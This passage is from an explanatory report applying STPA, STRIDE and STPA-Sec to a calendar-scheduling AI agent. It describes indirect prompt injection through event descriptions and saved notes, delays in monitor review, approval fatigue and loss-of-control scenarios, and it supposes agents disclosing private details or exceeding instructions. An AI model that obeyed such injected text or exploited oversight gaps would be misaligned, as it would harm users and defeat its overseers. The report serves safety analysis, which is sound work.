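| `update_event` | The agent leaves the work meeting at noon when the user has a medical appointment then (H-3). | The agent writes the reason for a move into a description that other participants can read (H-1). | The agent moves a meeting ten minutes before it starts, when some participants have stopped checking their email (H-2). | Not applicable, because the change is a single call |
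| `send_email` | The agent moves a meeting and does not tell one of the participants (H-2). | The agent tells Bob that the meeting moved because of a medical appointment (H-1). | The agent announces a new time before the update succeeds, and the calendar service then rejects it (H-2). | The run ends when only some of the participants have heard about a change (H-2). |

STPA represents order by letting an entry refer to earlier actions. For example, the entry "The agent announces a new time before the update succeeds" covers every run in which this happens, however many steps the run has. An analyst using an unrolled data flow diagram would have to find the same problem separately in each sequence.

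The analyst still has to think of the circumstances. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", which means only that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. An analyst could fill in every cell of the table and still miss a way for an email to do harm.

The number of scenarios to analyse also grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions. If each of these has four types of cause, there are 320 loss scenarios. They call this growth potentially exponential, but in their example it is linear, at 16 scenarios per control action. By the same count, the calendar agent's two commands could give 32 scenarios. The real number can be higher, because one command may be unsafe in several circumstances.

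### A step limit that leaves people uninformed

Suppose a developer limits each run to ten steps so that planted text can't keep the agent busy indefinitely. A meeting with n other participants takes n + 2 steps to move, because the agent lists the events, changes one and sends n emails. With a limit of K steps, the number of participants who hear about the change is at most

K − 2

If the meeting has 12 other participants, eight learn the new time and will arrive at three o'clock, while the four who do not will arrive at noon. The security limit caused the last entry in the table. It would have caused less harm if it had ended the run before the agent moved the meeting, because everyone would still have had the same time. An outsider could make this worse with a description that persuades the agent to call `list_events` several times before it sends any emails.

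A single `send_email` call has no duration, so it cannot stop too soon. The table therefore treats the whole series of emails as one continuing command. An analyst who treats each email separately would write that the agent fails to email the last four participants. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's brakes to show that both approaches identify the same problem.

The analysis should also include the agent program's own command to end the run. This command is unsafe when the program gives it after a meeting has moved but before every participant has been notified. The developer could have the program count the participants before it allows the update, or have ordinary code send the remaining notices when a run reaches its limit. Raising the limit to 20 would still leave the problem for meetings with more than 18 other participants.

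### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains why each unsafe control action might occur. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "delayed feedback" on their own, because a list hides how several causes combine. The analyst should instead write a scenario that connects the causes to the unsafe control action and the hazard.

**A false process model.** The agent asks the calendar service to move the work meeting, but the service rejects the change because Bob is the organiser. The service's reply begins with "Request received" and mentions the rejection further down. The agent acts as if the change had succeeded and tells everyone to come at three o'clock. Leveson and Thomas identify a common flaw, which is to assume that an earlier command worked, especially when no feedback shows whether it did.

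A process model can also be correct at first and become false later. Before the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, everyone involved believed that the chemical used to warm up the reactors would not react with the catalyst. Tests had originally shown this, but according to Leveson, the catalyst's composition changed over time and nobody repeated the tests.

The calendar agent is prone to stale beliefs because its context keeps old feedback alongside new feedback, whereas a simple thermostat replaces the old temperature with the new one. After the second step, the context contains a list that puts the meeting at noon and a confirmation that puts it at three o'clock, and the model has to work out which is current. If Bob cancels the meeting after the first step, the context doesn't show the cancellation. It may also contain a note from an earlier run that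 is months old.

**Missing feedback.** Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's did not. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Similarly, if Bob emails back that he can't come at three o'clock, the calendar agent never receives the message. It might take the lack of a reply as agreement, or keep sending him the same notice.

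**Delay.** Suppose the calendar service takes a minute to show a change. The agent moves the meeting, calls `list_events` to check, and sees the meeting still listed at noon. It moves the meeting again and sends another round of emails. Checking the result is normally sensible, but here each check leads to more unnecessary emails. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends that analysts consider such delays for any control loop.

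Leveson and Thomas also require scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but something else goes wrong. For instance, the agent might send Bob an accurate email that his spam filter removes.

To include security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause each scenario. An outsider who can write event descriptions controls part of the agent's feedback, and could deliberately give the agent a false process model by writing that Bob is away on Thursday. STPA-Sec, a variant of the method, develops this approach further.

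### Two agents moving one meeting

The dispute between the user's agent and Bob's agent is a problem of two controllers with one controlled process. The following details are invented for illustration. Each person is free at two of three possible times:

| | Noon | Three o'clock | Four o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Medical appointment | Free | Free |
| Bob | Free | Busy | Free |

Each agent sees only its own user's calendar and moves a clashing meeting to the earliest free time on it. The meeting therefore keeps moving between noon and three o'clock, although four o'clock would suit both people. Each agent has correct information about its own user's calendar, and each move resolves a real clash, but neither agent gets feedback about when the other person is free.

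This illustration also shows how an analyst can discover a missing hazard. Suppose the agents notify everyone within seconds of each move. Both agents satisfy REQ2 every time, and nobody has the wrong details for more than five minutes. H-3 applies only if the dispute continues until the meeting begins. Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe control action that matches none of the hazards may mean one is missing. The analyst could add H-4, in which an event's time keeps changing after participants have been notified, and a corresponding loss for the time they waste.

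Leveson and Thomas compare several ways of arranging controllers. Two controllers acting in parallel can respond quickly, but each may make wrong assumptions about the other. A chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it is slower and depends more on the controllers in the middle. For the calendar agents, a chain of command could mean that only the organiser's agent may move a meeting and the other agent has to send it a request. That would end the dispute, provided the organiser's agent can receive the request. Sharing free and busy times would let either agent find four o'clock, but with some loss of privacy.

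Experienced analysts can also easily miss conflicts between controllers. Leveson says the HAZOP at the fertiliser plant did not adequately cover interactions between controllers, including an automatic shutdown that could coincide with an operator's command to open a valve.

### STPA for an app built on a language model

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies a modified STPA to a simpler system, an app that runs in ChatGPT and recommends hiking trails using information it retrieves from a website. The paper treats the app's language model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or invent facts.

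They used another language model, GPT-4o, to suggest entries at each stage, and people reviewed them. The analysis covered 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. It produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. They say they would not have anticipated the hazard of the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

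The existing app had few controls to analyse, so Hong and colleagues used the hazards to design new ones. They chose three hazards, considered 10 to 15 possible designs for each, and checked whether the chosen designs created new problems. One design was a dashboard for monitoring the app. They found that nothing in the plan ensured an operator would look at the dashboard regularly, notice problems and keep watching despite frequent alerts.

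A long list of hazards, like Hong and colleagues', is hard to review for gaps, so Leveson and Thomas recommend combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. One of Hong and colleagues' hazards, that the app lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing solution rather than an unsafe state. An analyst who starts from it will tend to propose a dashboard, even if an automatic check would work better.

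Hong and colleagues describe their work as a position paper with one worked example, so it shows that the process is feasible but not how many problems the process misses. They chose a language model to help because STPA normally takes a lot of time and expertise, which most software developers lack. It is less certain that a model can supply that expertise. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise two earlier evaluations in which at most about half of the STPA results from language models were correct, and a third that found the models unreliable without human help. These evaluations used older models, but the model helping with the analysis could still make the same errors as the agent, particularly if both use the same model.

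### A language model as the controller

STPA is harder to apply when the controller is a language model. Leveson notes that conventional software may keep its process model in variables. An engineer can stop such a program and read the meeting time it has recorded. The calendar agent's nearest equivalent is its context, which an engineer can also read. But the context contains only the evidence, which may include both noon and three o'clock. The engineer can't be sure which time the model will use until it writes the email. The model's written reasoning gives a clue, but the model could mention three o'clock there and still write noon in the email.

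One way to avoid this is to keep the most important beliefs outside the model. The agent program could record each event's current time in an ordinary variable and insert that time into the email. The model would still write the rest of the email, but a mistaken belief about the time could no longer reach Bob through the inserted text.

The *control algorithm* is the procedure by which a controller chooses its commands. Leveson and Thomas distinguish algorithms that engineers implemented incorrectly from those they specified incorrectly, but both categories apply only if there is a specification. The calendar agent has only some instructions in English and a trained model, and Doshi and colleagues observe that the lack of explicit specifications in machine learning makes errors harder to predict. The model's output is also probabilistic, so the same context could lead to a harmless email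 in one run and a disclosure in the next.

An analyst therefore can't rule out an unsafe control action by reading the algorithm, and must assume the agent might make any call its tools accept. This barely affects the third step of STPA, which already assumes the worst case. It weakens the fourth step more, because "the model made a bad choice" explains almost any unsafe control action and gives the engineer nothing specific to fix. Scenarios about feedback, delay and failed commands remain useful because they concern parts of the system that engineers can inspect.

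The algorithm may also change without any change to the agent's own code. Leveson and Thomas list a third kind of flaw, in which an algorithm becomes inadequate over time, and a developer who switches to a newer model replaces the whole algorithm. Hong and colleagues analysed the decision to upgrade as a control action and concluded that data scientists could upgrade too early if they trusted a new version without checking how it worked with the rest of the app, or too late if they had too much data to review.

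Indirect prompt injection also blurs the distinction between commands and feedback. The supplier review's description reaches the agent as feedback but can act as a command, whereas a temperature reading can't give a thermostat instructions. The sender then controls the agent without having any authority over it. An analyst can represent this by adding another controller to the diagram for anyone who can write text that the agent reads, then asking what harmful commands that person could give.

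STPA has faced similar difficulties before, because it has always included human controllers. Nobody can read an operator's beliefs directly, and no written procedure fully determines what an operator will do. At Moerdijk, the operators kept adding heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson explains that they thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and expected alarms during a restart. An analyst can examine an agent's mistake in the same way, by asking what information its context contained and lacked.

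Investigators can ask human operators to explain their decisions. A model will also give an explanation, but it may not describe what caused the model's choice. But an engineer can run a model hundreds of times on the same context and change one fact, which is impossible with a person.

If the agent tells Bob about the medical appointment, it may have assumed that he already knew (a false process model), or it may have no effective rule against sharing medical details (a flaw in the control algorithm). To find out which, the engineer could add a sentence saying that Bob doesn't know about the appointment and count how often the agent still mentions it. If disclosures become much rarer, giving the agent better information about who knows what may help. If they continue at the same rate, the agent needs a stricter rule. The engineer should also test a sentence that mentions the appointment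 without saying what Bob knows, because drawing attention to the subject might by itself reduce disclosures.

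## Can people and monitors around an agent act in time?

In the calendar agent's control structure, the user sits above the agent. A company that ran thousands of these agents would probably add an automated monitor and a team to read its alerts. The user and the team form a second control loop, in which the agent is the controlled process. They receive feedback through logs, alerts and requests for approval, and they can refuse an action, reverse it or stop the agent.

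*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control over an AI system as a failure of the control loop around it. That loop can fail even if nobody is careless, because the agent completes its own cycle of acting and reading feedback in seconds, while a person needs longer to notice a problem, understand it and respond.

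### Adding up the delay

The delay D between a harmful action and the moment when a response takes effect has four parts:

D = detection + queueing + decision + effect

Suppose a monitor flags an action after 5 minutes, the alert waits 15 minutes for a reviewer, the reviewer takes 8 minutes to decide, and the command to stop takes 2 minutes to reach the agent. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in those 30 minutes. If the reviewer decided twice as fast, the agent could still take 156.

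A review delay of 30 minutes is realistic. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and alerts a team that can investigate. The investigation takes further time. The 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends, so the first action in a long run waits much longer for review. The table assumes that the agent acts every ten seconds and starts a new run as soon as it finishes one.

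| Length of the run | Longest wait for the first action's review | Actions taken meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | About 30 minutes | About 180 |
| 1 hour | 90 minutes | 540 |
| 8 hours | 8.5 hours | 3,060 |

Queueing time depends on workload and can grow abruptly. In the simplest model of a queue, alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one reviewer can handle an average of μ per hour. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then

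1 / (μ − λ) hours

If a reviewer can handle ten alerts an hour and five arrive each hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 12 minutes. If nine arrive each hour, the average is 60 minutes, and if ten or more arrive, the backlog keeps growing. A company that adds agents without adding reviewers can therefore go from a short delay to a very long one with little warning.

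All of this assumes that someone detects the problem, but detection can fail completely. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI erased its agents' first message board without knowing it existed.

### When a late response still helps

If the calendar agent moves a meeting to the wrong day, someone who notices half an hour later can usually move it back with one edit. But if it sends Bob an email that discloses the user's medical appointment, nobody can undo the disclosure. If the agent spent those 180 actions in its dispute with Bob's agent, at three calls per email, it could send 60 emails that the user couldn't recall.

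A reversible action can also become irreversible while it waits for review. If a participant sees the wrong day in the calendar and books a flight, moving the meeting back to the right day doesn't refund the ticket. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software, where automated systems can pick up a harmful change before the command to stop arrives. The command can itself do damage if it interrupts an operation halfway, just as the calendar agent's ten-step limit could leave some participants with the old time.

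Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding back its output whenever it works faster than its overseers can respond. Slowing every action would make most agents useless, since a three-step run would take an hour and a half if each step were delayed by 30 minutes. Holding back only the irreversible actions would cause less delay. For example, the calendar agent's program could keep each email in an outbox for 30 minutes.

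But delaying only the email would create the hazard from the STPA analysis in which participants have the wrong details for more than five minutes after a change. The program would have to hold the calendar change and the email together, so that everyone keeps the old time until both take effect. That doesn't work for a meeting that starts in ten minutes. The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the email in time. If the program sends it anyway, emails will go out unreviewed when the queue is long.

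### Missing owners and late commands

Carlucci and colleagues studied oversight of a coding agent used inside a generic AI company. They define loss of control as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. The company is a composite based on public documents from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, along with laws and research. The researchers assumed it already had monitoring, human code review, restricted environments for agents and an incident procedure, and applied three methods to see what could still go wrong.

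*System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) is a method for examining a system before its detailed design exists. The analyst uses a description of how people intend to operate the system to check whether every control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies don't publish such a description in one document, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation.

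They found four control actions with no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The third affects delay directly, because decisions take longer if staff have to work out after an alert who can pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents named an executive who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the corresponding authority to reduce deployment. But in their table, the same executive can also restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling, so the gap seems to concern who can act quickly once a model is in use. They also stress that companies may have people responsible for this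 who don't appear in public documents.

The second method, STPA, covered three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. One unsafe control action was a shutdown command from the safety and security team that reaches the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The analysis gave two explanations: the team recognises the problem but has to go through a slow approval procedure, or the warning is delayed or lost before it reaches the team. In both cases the command is correct and every component may be working, so a test of the shutdown command alone would not find the problem.

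In another of their scenarios, controllers become less watchful because each assumes that another will deal with a problem. A user might approve the calendar agent's email because a monitor will check it, while the monitoring team gives the email little attention because the user approved it.

### How working controls wear out

Carlucci and colleagues' third method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), is designed for harm that develops through ordinary work, where no single activity has to fail. The analyst describes the work as connected activities that each vary from day to day, and asks what happens when several vary at once. The researchers found four patterns, shown here with equivalents for the calendar agent.

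| Pattern | At the AI company | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controls loosen together | Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never caught anything, and review rules stay the same as the amount of code grows. | The developer permits more recipients and, in the same month, removes an alert that has never found a problem. |
| The model changes | Staff start using a new model while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. | A new model writes longer emails, and nobody has tested the check for private details on them. |
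| The agent's work becomes the standard | Code, tests and documentation written by the agent become the basis for judging its later code. | A reviewer decides whether a participant is normal by looking at meetings that the agent arranged. |
| The explanation comes first | A reviewer reads the agent's reasons before its code, and then looks for confirmation of them. | A request for approval begins by explaining that the new participant usually attends. |

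The first pattern can weaken a system much more than it weakens any single control. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently. All three then miss 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same pressure to work faster raises each control's miss rate to 30%, the combined rate rises to 2.7%, which is 27 times higher even though each control's rate has only tripled. The real combined rate could be higher, because controls that loosen for the same reason may also miss the same actions.

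The third pattern is a slow feedback loop. The agent writes code, the company adds it to the shared codebase, and the agent reads that codebase as context for its next task. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should detect it may gradually develop the same bias.

These patterns are possibilities that follow from the structure, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to show whether they occur at any company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. All three methods depend on judgement, so other analysts could draw a different structure and find different hazards. Language models suggested many of the candidate scenarios and patterns.

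FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines working toward the intended result, with nobody trying to defeat the controls, so it is unsuitable on its own for an agent under attack.

Despite these limits, the study shows what a company could measure. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Companies would need to repeat these measurements to find out whether the controls still work, because an audit when the agent is first deployed would show only that they exist. The researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since some of the figures would reveal security details.

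### Asking before every action

An agent that has to wait for a person's permission can't act before that person has had a chance to stop it, but the wait delays the work. Code review shows this trade-off. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. While a change waits for approval, it stays out of the project.

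This arrangement is weak because it depends on the reviewer paying attention. If the calendar agent runs 20 times a week and makes three calls per run, the user receives 60 requests a week, nearly all of them harmless. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading such requests and accept them anyway.

Approval rates alone can't show how common this is. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A careful user would also accept 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless.

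The August article reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate was so low, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

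The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaces most requests with an automated check. That check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The published figures suggest that using both the check and the person would have added little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with their overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

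Yu and colleagues studied seven months of real work. They divided each reviewer's history into tenths and found that the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over a similar period. They think the most likely explanation is *habituation*, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly.

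Reviewers may instead have been responding to better code, which would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and all the main agents were updated during the period. They also point out that reviewers who became more approving wrote fewer comments, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to criticise. Even at the end of the period, most reviews did not result in approval.

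Some users stop answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and files. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, so more attention wouldn't have helped. For example, a user asked to approve a short command that runs a script can't see what the script contains.

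*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may also come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. One interviewee had refused several requests but, without feedback, couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set.

### Asking less often

The case for selective confirmation is that people may decide better when requests are rare and concern something they understand. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the agent's intended work as a whole, so a user can compare it with the original request. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they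 would catch.

Experienced users seem to have moved towards selective oversight on their own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic usage study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that grew with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as slight. These users may be changing how they supervise rather than giving up on supervision. However, watching and interrupting brings back the delay, because the agent no longer waits for approval before it acts.

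Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of asking users for permission. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

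| Design | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

When a model screened the approval requests first, it removed almost half of them, with only a small difference in protection. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so a participant had approved each one that went ahead. Receiving fewer requests did not make participants stricter, but 18 actions may be too few to cause much fatigue.

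The users' own rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, without anyone having to pay attention at the time. However, Yan recruited extra people only for the group that set its own rules, and that group's difference from the screened group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. An action beyond the task may also be welcome, since most participants in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

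People in the first group blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, while the testers had to interpret commands. This fits what *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, that a request should show whether the user could recover from the action.

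Selective confirmation depends on choosing the right actions to ask about. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, so that a person decides only what fixed rules leave open. Anthropic's automated check hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the case as if the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

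For the calendar agent, the program could move meetings without asking and request approval only before it gives event details to someone new. The user might then see one or two requests a week instead of 60. On Thursday, the request would show the budget meeting, the stranger's address and a warning that the user can't take the details back once the agent has sent them. If the user is asleep, the program should leave the meeting where it is until morning.

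## How do security threat modelling and hazard analysis compare, and can they be combined?

An analyst using either STRIDE or STPA would find the email that tells Bob about the user's medical appointment. With STRIDE, the analyst would start from the flow of emails to recipients and ask what it could disclose, while with STPA, the analyst would start from a leak of private information and ask when `send_email` could cause one.

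| | STRIDE | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A diagram of parts and data flows | Losses that stakeholders want to prevent |
| Unit of analysis | One part or flow, paired with one type of threat | One command, in the circumstances that make it unsafe |
| Adversary | Behind most of the questions | One possible cause among several |
| Time and feedback | Missing unless the analyst unrolls the loop | In the control loops, the questions about timing and order, and the scenarios about delay |
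| Confidentiality | One of the six categories | Included if the analyst lists a leak as a loss |
| What adds work | More parts and flows, and more steps if the analyst unrolls the loop | More commands, and more circumstances for each |

### What each analysis finds in the calendar agent

The next table sorts the main findings of the two walk-throughs. These are illustrations, and another analyst might have put some entries in different rows.

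| Found with | Finding |
|---|---|
| Both | The agent tells Bob about the medical appointment. |
| Both | An outsider's event description misleads the agent. |
| STRIDE only | Someone sends an invitation in the name of Bob's manager. |
| STRIDE only | The calendar's log doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from the user's. |
| STPA only | A step limit ends the run before every participant has heard about a change. |
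| STPA only | Bob refuses the new time, but his reply never reaches the agent. |
| STPA only | Two agents keep moving the same meeting. |
| Neither | The agent saves an outsider's rule in its notes and follows it in a later run. |
| Neither | A tool changes its behaviour after the developer has approved it. |

An analyst using STPA could discover the forged invitation by asking how the agent might get false information about a sender, but STPA doesn't specifically prompt that question, whereas spoofing is the first item on STRIDE's list. The step limit is hard to find with STRIDE because a security measure that works as the developer intended doesn't look like a threat.

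The saved rule escapes both analyses. STRIDE does prompt a question about tampering with the notes file, but an analyst could answer it by letting only the agent program write to the file. The agent would still save the attacker's rule through that program. The STPA control structure includes `update_event`, `send_email` and the command to end a run, but it omits saving a note, which isn't a tool call. Saving a note changes what the agent believes in later runs, so the analyst can add it as a command and check it in the usual four ways:

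- **Not given:** The agent doesn't record that the user has withdrawn a standing instruction.
- **Given:** The agent saves a rule from an outsider's event description.
- **Wrong time or order:** The agent notes a meeting's new time before the calendar service confirms it.
- **Applied too long:** The agent keeps the rule about the organiser after the user deletes the invitation.

The second and fourth entries together describe the attack that began on Monday and leaked the budget meeting on Thursday. STPA can therefore represent persistent state well if the analyst remembers to include it in the control structure.

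### Preventing vulnerable states

STPA-Sec applies STPA to security. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) propose that security specialists, operators and experts in the field work together to identify the states in which a system is vulnerable, and then keep the system out of them. A threat is often the immediate cause of a loss, but Young and Leveson focus on the wider structure that let the system enter a state the threat could exploit. The analyst first decides which states to prevent, then asks who might cause the loss.

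The calendar agent is in a vulnerable state when it has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. A team that starts from threats might block the supplier review attack and then its reworded variants one at a time. Preventing the vulnerable state blocks them all, including variants nobody has thought of. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compare this with strengthening a castle's walls without needing to know who the enemy is.

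Under this approach, the developer would have to remove something useful to keep the calendar agent out of this state, which it enters in almost every run.

### Does STPA-Sec neglect secrecy?

Critics argue that STPA-Sec suits the analysis of attacks on machinery better than attacks on information. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of a 2016 paper, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner objected that STPA-Sec gives too little guidance on deliberate attacks, leaves out exchanges of data that don't directly control anything, and doesn't adequately cover properties such as confidentiality.

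For example, suppose a thief copies a backup of the calendar agent's notes file. The thief gives the agent no commands and doesn't change its feedback, and the agent keeps scheduling meetings correctly. A diagram of control loops may not include the backup, but an analyst using STRIDE would draw it as a data store and ask who could read it.

Yu and colleagues respond with an extension called STPA-DFSec, which replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions, such as encrypting or transmitting data. Each function receives inputs, processes them and produces outputs. The analyst considers whether a function could lead to harm by not running, running under the wrong conditions or taking too long, then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, how other parts call it, its computing resources and its connections. For the calendar agent, backing up the notes file would be one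 function, and putting the notes into the context would be another.

Yu and colleagues tested the extension on a system that lets drivers lock and unlock a car with a smartphone, and analysed the same system with ordinary STPA-Sec. Every loss scenario from the STPA-Sec analysis had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also produced additional ones. They conclude that the data-flow version shows where a problem occurs (in which function), while STPA-Sec shows when (during which use of the system). They recommend the data-flow version if data is the main asset and STPA-Sec if the main aim is to provide a service. The calendar agent needs both, since it holds private information and has to notify people on time.

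The test provides only weak support for the claim about secrecy. Its example of an additional scenario is an attacker who uses up computing resources so that a task finishes late, which is an availability problem. The STPA-Sec analysis also identified a possible leak when the car's door controller registers with a server, because leaks had been listed as a vulnerability at the start. An analyst can therefore include secrecy in STPA-Sec, but the method offers less help in finding the details. Both analyses were carried out by the same people, who acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

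SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis) combines the two traditions from the other direction. It adds STRIDE to the hazard analysis and risk assessment that car makers use, so that engineers can see how a security problem affects safety. For the calendar agent, an analyst might start with the forged invitation from Bob's manager and then consider the harm if it causes the user to miss a medical appointment. In a companion paper, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), Yu and colleagues class SAHARA as a component-based method because the analyst first divides the system into parts. It is therefore likely to miss the same harmful sequences as STRIDE.

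### Three methods on one ship

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies all three methods to a ship's controls. In CORAS, analysts draw diagrams that connect attackers, human errors and equipment failures to the incidents they could cause. The study concentrates on the ballast tanks, which hold water to keep the ship stable. A bridge controller passes information to an engine controller, which tells a pump to change the water level. The wrong level could damage or sink the ship.

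| Method | What the researchers analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-Sec | One command, "start pump" | 17 unsafe control actions |
| STRIDE | The bridge controller, engine controller and ballast tank | 18 threats, 7 of them rated high risk |
| CORAS | The same three components and the ship as a whole | Diagrams of how threats lead to incidents such as a wrong water level |

The counts of 18 threats and 17 unsafe control actions don't show which method works better. The 18 threats are six categories for each of three components. The 17 unsafe control actions include the same three causes of a compromised engine controller (a person, a component failure or an outside hacker) twice, once for the pump starting wrongly and once for it not starting. Leveson and Thomas's procedure puts these causes in the loss scenarios.

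The researchers found that STPA-Sec led them to consider a compromised engine controller, but not how an attacker could compromise it. STRIDE gave them an orderly list of attacks but didn't cover safety. CORAS showed how problems spread, but the analysts had to find the threats by brainstorming. None of the three methods covered how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

Sahay and colleagues therefore recommend using STRIDE's threats as input to CORAS and STPA-Sec. They demonstrated this only with CORAS, in a diagram where spoofing, tampering, repudiation and denial of service all lead to a wrong water level.

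The ship is also a poor test of confidentiality. The researchers rated information disclosure a low risk for all three components, because reading the pump's data would not help an attacker much. They criticise STPA-Sec for leaving confidentiality out of its causes, but they base this on the method itself, not on the ship's results. For the calendar agent, by contrast, disclosure is one of the most serious losses.

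### A controlled experiment with students

There is better evidence on how STPA compares with older safety methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method before using it.

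| Method | Average share of safety requirements found | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

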